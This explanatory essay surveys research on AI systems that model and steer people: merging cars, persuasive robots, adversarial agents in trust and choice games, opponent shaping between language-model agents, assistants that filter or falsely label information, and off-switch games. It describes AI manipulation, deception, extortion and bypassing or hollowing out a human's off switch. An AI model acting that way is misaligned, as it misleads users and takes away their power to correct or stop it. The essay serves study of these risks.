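A regulator worried about steering might want to stop machines from planning around how people will react to them. The simplest rule would remove those reactions from the car's model, so that it treats everyone else's path as fixed. In dense traffic, that car freezes. It still influences people, since a car stuck at the end of a slip road makes everyone behind it brake, but its plans don't account for that influence.

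A narrower rule could let the car predict other drivers' reactions but forbid including those reactions in its objective. This would rule out the terms the researchers added for the other driver's speed and position. The car could still merge in front of someone to arrive sooner, because that objective doesn't include the other driver's speed.

A rule that let the car rely on other drivers' reactions for safety, but not benefit from them, would raise the same problem as the row of pedestrians. In heavy traffic there is no gap until another driver makes one, so the whole benefit of merging depends on that driver's reaction. If the car's objective leaves out that reaction, the car will never have a reason to merge. For a ban to work, the regulator therefore has to specify which reactions a machine may count on. Most drivers would accept slowing a little for a merging car, but few would accept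 a car that blocked two lanes to move them into a third.

Another option is to penalize the car whenever it makes another driver worse off. Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley proposed such a "courtesy" term, as CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017) reports. In the example above, edging a quarter of the way in loses the driver 80 points on the driver's own scale, and the car would weigh that loss against its own gain.

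The courtesy penalty depends on what the researchers compare the driver's situation with. According to The Next Web (2018), they considered what the driver could have done if the car had not been there, if it had been there only to help, or if it had carried on as before. These comparisons can give very different results. A car that is already a quarter of the way into the lane and stays there leaves the driver 80 points worse off by the first comparison and no worse off by the last. Courtesy in this sense also requires an estimate of R_H, so the car needs the same human model that lets it pressure other drivers.

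### From changing actions to changing minds

A merging car can make a driver brake without changing how fast the driver wants to go. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot include changes in the person in its plans. The variable θ_H represents what the person currently believes or wants, such as how heavy a robot arm feels to control or which goal to aim for. A neural network learns from recordings how θ_H changes with experience. The robot's actions are part of that experience, so it can choose them for what they will teach the person.

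In the teaching experiments, the robot's score at each moment was

−‖θ_H − θ\*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ\* is the arm's true physics, u_H is the person's command and u is the movement the arm actually made. The robot loses points while the person is wrong about the arm, and loses points for interfering.

Ten people used hand gestures to guide a real robot arm, programmed to drift to one side, around four targets. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the drift at first, and people's commands became closer to optimal than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). In a questionnaire afterwards, though, they reported no significant difference in how well they had performed or how well they understood the arm. Tian and colleagues suspect that the sessions, at about a minute per attempt, were too short for people to feel the difference. The robot improved people's skill without their noticing that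 they had learned more, which was harmless here because the arm really did drift.

The paper's other simulations are more worrying. In them, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays. Only one tray has room, and only the robot can sense this. The robot is scored on finishing the task in the right tray with little interference. The score has no term for changing the person's mind, but the robot still changes it by pushing hard early on. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step it resists the person, or 30 points over 30 steps. If three steps of harder pushing lose 4 points each and end the disagreement, the robot loses only 12 points.

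The researchers also tested a robot whose model of people did not allow for them changing their minds. It pushed too weakly to persuade anyone, kept losing points, and ended up carrying out the person's commands. A robot that ignores its own influence gets stuck in a crowd, but here it deferred to the person, which is roughly what many people would want from a robot that might be wrong. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot has better information than the person, which is true of the trays in this experiment. If its sensor were faulty, the same calculation would lead the robot to persuade the person to use a full tray.

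This may count as updating under Russell's distinction, since a person who learned that a tray was full would choose another one. Tian and colleagues concede in a footnote that the person's underlying wishes could stay constant while only the immediate goal changes, but they expect that robots will often fail to represent the difference. They also warn that if the model leaves out a human bias, the network will absorb it into θ_H, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives a reason to expect this, since behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a bias from a preference.

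### A coach that plans for its own absence

AI driving coaches teach people to handle a racing car by sharing the controls. One recent coach fades its help over the session on a fixed schedule. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, used that method as a rival for their own coach, which they tested on people learning to race drones in a simulator. Both coaches mix the learner's command with an expert program's:

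command sent to the drone = λ · expert + (1 − λ) · learner

Their coach adjusts λ from moment to moment, based on where the drone is and how skilled the learner seems. Its objective is what the paper calls the value of independence, the learner's expected score from that point on if the coach stopped helping. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not an assistance game, because the two players want different things. The learner wants a good lap and will accept more help to get it, while the coach gains nothing from a good lap that the learner couldn't have flown alone.

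The value of independence takes a lot of computation to calculate, so during training the coach is rewarded whenever a simulated learner's skill increases. The simulated learners are Boltzmann-rational, and their rationality β rises with skill. Most assistants treat a person's β as fixed and adapt to it, which can mean taking decisions away from people who choose badly. This coach has an incentive to raise β and then let people make their own decisions.

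The 33 participants flew two laps alone, practised for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches, and flew two more laps alone. The third coach corrected the learner as little as it could while keeping the drone safe and on course.

| Coach | Average fall in lap time | Average fall in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for independence | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
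| Minimal correction | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The new coach's learners clearly improved, but with eleven people in each group, the differences between coaches were not statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16). No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may have come from the 40 minutes of flying practice rather than the coaching.

Unlike the driver on the motorway, these learners knew that an AI was trying to change them and had come for that purpose. They also rated their own improvement higher than the other two groups rated theirs. But they may not have noticed all the ways the coach influenced them. The coach can step back and let a learner fail when failing is likely to teach them something, and a pilot who has just hit a gate may not be able to tell whether the coach let it happen.

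## Learned models of players in economic games

The designers of the drone coach trained it on simulated learners whose behaviour they had written as formulas. In economic games, researchers can instead learn the human model from data, because they can record thousands of people making the same few choices for small sums of money. Two research groups each trained one neural network to predict such players and another to steer the predicted players towards a goal. One group called the second network an adversary, while the other used it to design a rule for sharing money, which most of the people who tried it voted for.

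### An adversary that practises on a model

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) models people with a recurrent neural network trained on data from people playing ordinary versions of each task. After each turn, the network takes in the person's action, the reward they got and what they see now, and updates its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes the game so far. It then gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

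The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that controls what the player sees or which choices earn a reward. Training it on real people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained it on the human model and rewarded it when the simulated player did what they wanted. In most of the experiments with real people, the human model tracked each game as it was played, and the adversary used the model's internal state to choose its next move.

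In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. An adversary aimed to make people choose one square more often, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square and do so before the person chose. The human model was trained on data from 484 earlier players. The 157 new participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest (p < 0.001).

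The adversary steered players toward the target square by hiding the other square's rewards, placing them on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square on the next turn.

These tactics depended on a model of people specifically. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time.

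In another task, people had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes across the 350 trials, and it received no information about the person playing. It still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 among 139 participants (p < 0.001), mostly by moving rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes. So a system with a good enough model of people in general can steer someone it isn't observing.

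### One model of investors, two objectives

The last task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them, c, to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee sends back x. The investor ends the round with 20 − c + x and the trustee with 3c − x. These are equal when

x = 2c − 10

An investor who sends 10 units should therefore get 10 back, which leaves both players with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make the two equal, because the investor is ahead even when the trustee returns nothing.

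People played the investor. The human model had learned from 232 people whose trustee made random repayments, and the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* gives its size as only three recurrent cells. The researchers trained two trustees on this model, one rewarded for its own earnings and the other penalized for any difference between the two players' total earnings at the end of the game.

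The selfish trustee then played 209 people, and the fair one played 155. The selfish trustee earned significantly more than the fair or random trustee, and the fair trustee left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two (p < 0.001 for both results).

Both trustees began by repaying generously when investors sent little, which encouraged the investors to send more. The fair trustee needed larger investments because it could not equalize the two players' earnings when investments were small. Later, it repaid in proportion to what the investor had sent, while the selfish trustee cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. An investor who had seen only the opening rounds would have had little evidence to tell the two apart.

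Dezfouli and colleagues point out that their method can serve cooperative ends, and they use the fair trustee to demonstrate this. But the trustee's objective covers only the gap between the two players' earnings, and nobody asked the investors what they wanted. The trustee scores equally well if the investor sends 5 units and gets nothing back, leaving both with 15, or sends all 20 and gets half of the tripled sum back, leaving both with 30.

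The adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation. This may be because the model was trained only on ordinary play, and an adversary can push people into situations where the model predicts their behavior poorly.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) cites the adversary experiments as a precedent for its method. In the paper's game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players.

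If the referee always splits the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to that player and 1.2 to the other three combined. When all four players have 10 coins and contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others end with 12 each. Contributions tend to fall over time under this rule. To make the problem harder, the researchers usually gave one player 10 coins a round and the other three fewer, sometimes only 2.

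They trained simulated players on about 4,000 records from pilot games to predict how much a person would contribute next. They also needed to predict votes, and found that the best predictor was a player's payout relative to their endowment, the number of coins they received each round. A simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · d))

where d is the difference between the player's total payouts under A and B, divided by their endowment. Suppose the two rules are identical, except that over the whole game A moves 2 coins from a player with an endowment of 10 to a player with an endowment of 2. For the poorer player d is 1, and the probability of a vote for A rises from 0.50 to 0.80. For the richer player d is −0.2, and it falls only to 0.43. A referee trained to win votes therefore gains by taking from the rich player, up to the point where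 that player stops contributing. It needs the human model to find out where that point is.

The trained referee paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, which favoured poorer players. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. New groups then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted between the two.

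| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their endowment each player contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| AI rule trained on rational players | Mostly to poorer players, when endowments differ | 57.2% of 736 |
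| Trained human referees | As the referee decides | 62.4% of 244 |

The fourth comparison tests whether the human data mattered. The researchers trained another referee the same way but with simulated players who learned to maximize their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this referee neglected the rich player. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players the rule was supposed to favour. With equal endowments, people had no clear preference between the two referees.

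The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded less to contributions than the AI did, and gave too little to poor players who contributed generously.

When all players had the same endowment, the AI overpaid contributors. *Deep mechanism design*, a later review of this research, suggests that it did so to help people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. The trustees' generous early repayments worked in much the same way.

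A follow-up, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), replaced the fund with a common pool that could run out. An AI allocated resources from the pool to players, who could either return them with interest or keep the proceeds. The researchers again trained networks to behave like human players and used them to develop the allocator. It based how much it gave on the size of the pool and temporarily gave less to players who had not returned resources. Real players ended up with a larger surplus under this allocator than under simpler rules, such as one that rewarded only cooperators.

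### What the votes establish

The vote-winning referee and the selfish trustee both got people to hand over money by making each person's payout depend on how much they handed over. One reason to count only the referee as helpful is that it can divide the fund but not take from it, so any gain from higher contributions goes to the players. Each player also benefits when the others contribute, which no player can bring about alone. But the referee does hurt some players. For example, someone who would have earned 22 by free riding is worse off under a rule that punishes free riders.

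The votes are a further reason, and better evidence than a researcher's opinion of what is fair. People played under both rules before voting, then played a final paid block under one of them. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The first row of the table is the most relevant to steering. The strict egalitarian referee in effect did nothing, so the roughly two thirds who voted against it preferred a referee that pushed them to contribute over one that left them alone.

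If votes mostly follow payouts, a majority vote is good evidence that a rule paid most people better and weaker evidence that they thought it fair. Three of the four players were usually the poorer ones, so a rule could win by favouring them at the expense of the fourth. Koster, Balaguer and their co-authors acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective. In the most unequal games, the AI also lost its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule, getting 47.4% of the vote, which was not reliably different from half.

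The players learned each rule only by playing under it and didn't know who had designed it. Their votes therefore can't show whether they would accept a rule they knew an AI had designed, and Koster and colleagues say the results do not support government by AI.

Using votes as both the training objective and the test is also a problem. In a short game, a referee can do little to win votes except pay people. A referee that dealt with the same people for years, and could also talk to them, might win more votes by changing what they wanted. Russell has the same worry about recommender systems.

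### Abilities that serve cooperation and coercion

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sets out a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. It lists understanding others among the main abilities required, since an agent that can't predict how others will respond can't tell whether cooperating will benefit it.

The same paper warns that these abilities also help with coercion. Understanding a target reveals its weaknesses. An agent that learns to make others believe its honest messages may learn to make them believe lies, and a means of making promises credible also makes threats credible. Removing coercion altogether could undermine cooperation, which often depends on punishment. For example, the vote-winning referee punished free riders by withholding their share.

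The paper nevertheless proposes that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability are good on balance. Cooperation benefits the people who cooperate, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched. This argument requires both sides to improve. In the trust game, the trustee had trained on a model of investors, while the investors had only their own caution and ten rounds of play, which did not cancel the trustee's advantage.

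*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more concerned with such inequalities. It warns that differences in size and training data may make it easier for some models to deceive others, including models acting on behalf of other people. One of its examples is a trading agent that researchers trained to maximize profit. The agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about market conditions, although deception was not part of its objective.

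### Shaping how another agent learns

The trustee's early generosity worked because investors were learning from it. Research on opponent shaping examines this kind of influence between AI agents. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting "to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics", though "steer" is more neutral.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. An ordinary "naive" learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ in whatever direction raises its own expected score V₁, as if the other player's strategy θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of its own, and maximizes its score after that step:

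V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the size of the other player's step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can differentiate through it, which adds a second term to its own update:

change in θ₁ = δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

where δ is the size of the agent's own step. The driverless car used a similar derivative to work out how a driver would react over the next few moments. LOLA predicts how the other player's strategy will change.

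A simplified trust game shows what the extra term does. An investor sends an amount y between 0 and 1, and the trustee receives 3y and returns a fraction r of it. The investor gains 3ry − y and the trustee gains 3y(1 − r). The slope of the trustee's gain with respect to r is −3y, so a naive trustee keeps lowering r. Once r falls below 1/3, the investor loses money and learns to send less.

A LOLA trustee also counts the investor's next step, which is η(3r − 1). Raising r increases this step at a rate of 3η, and each extra unit the investor sends is worth 3(1 − r) to the trustee. The slope becomes

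−3y + 9η(1 − r)

With y = 0.5, r = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the naive slope is −1.5 and the LOLA slope is +1.2, so the LOLA trustee repays more. This isn't kindness, because the trustee would repay a smaller share once the investor had learned to send everything. At y = 0.5 it would settle on r = 2/3, where each side gains 0.5. At y = 1 it would settle on r = 1/3, where the investor only breaks even and the trustee gains 2.

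Most experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Nobody had programmed this strategy, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026) it surprised the researchers.

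Shaping can also produce extortion. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent that can shape an opponent without knowing how it learns. The agent treats each game as one move in a longer contest, with the opponent learning between games, and maximizes its total score over the contest. Against naive learners, it discovered an extortion strategy that mathematicians first described in 2012. The strategy links the two players' scores so that the victim gains by cooperating more, but the extortioner gains disproportionately. When two such agents trained against each other, they cooperated.

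### Language models that shape each other

In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that opponent shaping had not yet carried over to language-model agents. By October, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) had demonstrated it with two copies of a small language model of about 2 billion parameters. One copy, the opponent, learned after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, received a running tally of past outcomes and learned only after five games, so its training rewarded it for how the opponent changed in between.

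| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The numbers are average points per round. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can get a smaller, guaranteed reward by hunting a hare alone. Ordinary learners usually hunted hares, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it.

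The opponent faced the same payoffs in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but changing the shaper's objective alone raised the opponent's score from 0.10 to 2.86. Playing better against the selfish shaper would probably have gained the opponent much less. That shaper cooperated often at first, then just enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then less and less. By the end, the opponent was earning far less than the 1.00 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

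Training can make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. The resulting agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated, but defected against agents that always defected.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation can emerge without any special shaping method. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from the history of play, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Since nobody told the agents which opponent they faced, they learned to work it out and adapt during the game.

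This ability made the agents vulnerable. When the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. But when two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate until both did. Agents that knew from the start whom they were playing, or that had never played against the fixed strategies, ended up defecting.

Both kinds of experiment suggest that cooperation replaces extortion when each side can change how the other plays. Lu and colleagues note that a victim could in principle resist by recognizing that the extortioner can also change its strategy, and punishing the extortioner until it does. The investors in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game could withhold money, but they could not make the selfish trustee fairer, because its training had finished before they began to play.

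## An assistant that withholds information from its user

The selfish trustee exploited investors because it had a goal of its own. But even an assistant with no goal except its user's can serve that goal best by controlling what the user sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for assistance games in which neither player sees everything.

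They call an action observation-interfering if another action available to the assistant would have had exactly the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but given the user more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting parts of it.

An assistant that knows nothing beyond what its user knows never needs to interfere with what the user sees. Suppose an assistant installs CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. With a log, the user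 runs it only if the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may show that its installation failed.

### Deleting true entries from a list

The result changes when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. In the next example, the user asks for a list of the CUDA versions available to install. Only the assistant can see which are compatible with the machine's other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. The pair gain 1 point if the user installs a compatible version. If one of four available versions is compatible, the user succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and every time if the assistant removes the other three. Every optimal assistant in this game interferes, even though the user makes the best choice the list allows.

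This seems to contradict a classic theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, writes it as

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum runs over the things E a person might learn and each maximum is over the available actions f. The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Free information can't make a rational person worse off on average, because they could always ignore it and act as before. Yet the user with the shorter list does better.

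Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the user knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, they can infer that every remaining version is compatible as well as available, which they couldn't infer from the full list. Emmons and colleagues redefine interference to account for what the user could infer from the policy, and they prove that every such game has an optimal solution without interference. The proof reuses Good's idea. If a more informative policy with the same effects exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the user can ignore the extra detail.

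The user in this example can install the right version without knowing the assistant's policy. But a user who takes the short list at face value may wrongly conclude that the other versions are unavailable. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs, though few users of real assistants know the policy.

Withholding information can also help a user when someone with opposing goals receives the same advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies games in which an attacker and a defender both receive an AI's advice. It proves that in some of these games, the AI can help the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing all of it.

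An assistant that could message its user freely would not need to delete anything, because it could name the compatible versions. Emmons and colleagues proved this in general, but they note that messages take the user's time and that the user may not understand them.

### Misleading the user to learn what they want

An assistant can also use interference to learn about the user's preferences. Suppose a user picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about whether the processors come from AMD or Intel. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so the user's choice would reveal only their preference between AMD and Intel. Later, the assistant must choose between graphics chips and ordinary processors for the user, and the right choice is worth 10 points.

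The best assistant makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine and watches what the user picks. The false label reduces the reward from the first job by at most 1 point. If the assistant initially considered both preferences equally likely, knowing the user's preference raises the second job's expected reward from 5 to 10. The driverless car that edged into people's lanes to see how they reacted used the same method, but it did not show them anything false.

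This result assumes that the user picks whatever is best for the current job. A user could instead follow a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines". In the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot could work out the code because each shape suggested its own first move. Here, neither of the two ordinary processors is an obvious choice to stand for graphics chips.

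Messages from the assistant to the user don't remove this reason to interfere, because the assistant is the one that lacks information. If the user can also send messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes and the user chooses naturally. Emmons and colleagues accept that an assistant with one decision to make should just ask, but they think asking before every decision would be a burden.

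### Hiding how much is at stake

The last reason for interference is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show either the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better option. Neither the user nor the assistant has private information, and the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

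A user who has read the summary expects the better option to be worth 4, and picks it with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.98. A user who has read the manual picks it with probability 0.999 when it is worth 7, but only 0.73 when it is worth 1. The expected scores are

- summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93
- manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86

The assistant therefore shows the summary. Emmons and colleagues say this is because a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length or difficulty. The whole gain comes from hiding the stakes, which makes the user as careful over 1 point as over 4. For a much more error-prone user (β = 0.1), the manual is better, scoring 2.60 to the summary's 2.39, because such a user benefits more from knowing when 7 points are at stake.

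The example also treats carelessness over small stakes as a mistake. Someone might reasonably decide that a 1-point choice isn't worth much thought, and the summary would then trick them into thinking harder than they wanted to. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an observer can't tell from the user's choices alone which description is right.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off in a shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides the products it expects to have the lowest second quality, and the user picks from the rest based only on the first. Hiding products lets the assistant's knowledge influence the choice, but what the user knows about the hidden products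 goes unused.

When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself. As the user became more rational, hiding too many products lowered the score more. When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the score. The benefit of hiding products grew as the assistant had more private information.

The two extremes can be worked out exactly. These are the average scores when the assistant sees its quality for two of the products:

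| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

An assistant that mistook the perfect chooser for a random one would hide four products and score 1.21 instead of 1.35. It would also have trouble discovering its mistake, because a user who sees only one product has no chance to show good judgement.

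The assistant in all these games has the same objective as the user. It hides information because its human model predicts that a fully informed user would choose worse or reveal too little. The shared objective gives the assistant no reason to make its work look better than it is, but the assistant can still gain when the user acts on incomplete or false information. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are filtering information and let users override it. None of this work involved human subjects.

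### Why an uncertain AI leaves its off switch alone

A user who can't check what an assistant is hiding might at least want to be able to stop it. An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent that, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about what the human wants can remove this reason. Their AI is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three choices:

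- act at once, bypassing the switch, for a score of U
- propose the action and wait, for a score of U if the human allows it and 0 if the human presses the switch
- switch itself off, for a score of 0

The AI doesn't know U. A rational human who does know it will allow the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting scores whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never worse than U and never worse than 0, and therefore

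E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the AI thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Neth retells an example of Russell's in which an assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice will agree 60% of the time, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, so a more confident assistant gains much less by asking.

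### Why the answer has to be Alice's own

This argument works only if Alice's answer depends on U. Suppose she agreed with probability p whatever the hotel was worth to her. In the first example, asking would then be worth 10p, which can't beat the 10 from simply booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from waiting, when the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

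gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and a correction means that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term measures how closely the human's decisions follow U, and the second is the expected loss if the corrections were random. If the decisions don't follow U at all, the AI has no reason to wait. In the paper's example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

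Steering can make the human's decision just as uninformative. Suppose the assistant describes the hotel so persuasively that Alice always agrees. Asking is then worth only 10, the same as booking without asking. The assistant has technically deferred to her, but her power to refuse no longer has any effect. The assistant also loses 8 points by steering her, so if it depends on Alice to find out what she wants, it has a reason not to steer her answer.

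That reason disappears if the description changes what Alice wants. If it made her value the hotel 40 points more, the range would become 0 to 100, and an assistant scored on her new preferences would expect 50 points, compared with 18 from asking honestly. Neth sets this possibility aside but notes that it may be important.

An assistant with a good human model can also predict the user's answer instead of asking for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the AI has other sources of information about U, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning. If the assistant could predict Alice's answer perfectly, it would earn the same 18 points without asking. If asking then lowered its score even slightly, it would not ask, and Alice would lose her chance to correct a wrong prediction.

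Neth's main objection is that answers can be misleading. Alice may lie, deceive herself or be misheard. In the second hotel example, the assistant should book without asking if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, booking the hotel is still worth 2.8 points on average after a "no", because missing a hotel she would love is worse than booking one she would mildly dislike. In the first example, where the assistant is less sure, asking is better until about 31% of answers are wrong. Neth also argues that real AI systems may not satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem, for example because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation.

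*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the result assumes an AI already trying to maximize the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It also cites Carey and Everitt, who list as a separate requirement that the AI keep people informed enough to request a shutdown.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI may bypass a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code scores:

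| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which scores (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. In the best pair of policies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which scores (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

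An AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but in a variant that Garber and colleagues constructed, giving the user more information makes the AI defer less. The AI always asks permission when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but it runs one type of code without asking when the user knows the full number. The full number lets the user judge the other type precisely, but only if a request for permission always means that type. Adding one message to those the AI can send may also make it defer less often, though it can always defer if it can share everything it knows.

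Some users won't draw conclusions from the fact that the AI asked. Garber and colleagues proved that giving such a user more information can lower the shared score, so the AI may do better if the user knows less. They also question whether a higher score is always good for the user, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and proves that a small set of separate utility functions is enough to make the AI corrigible. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach ranks the functions in strict order and doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

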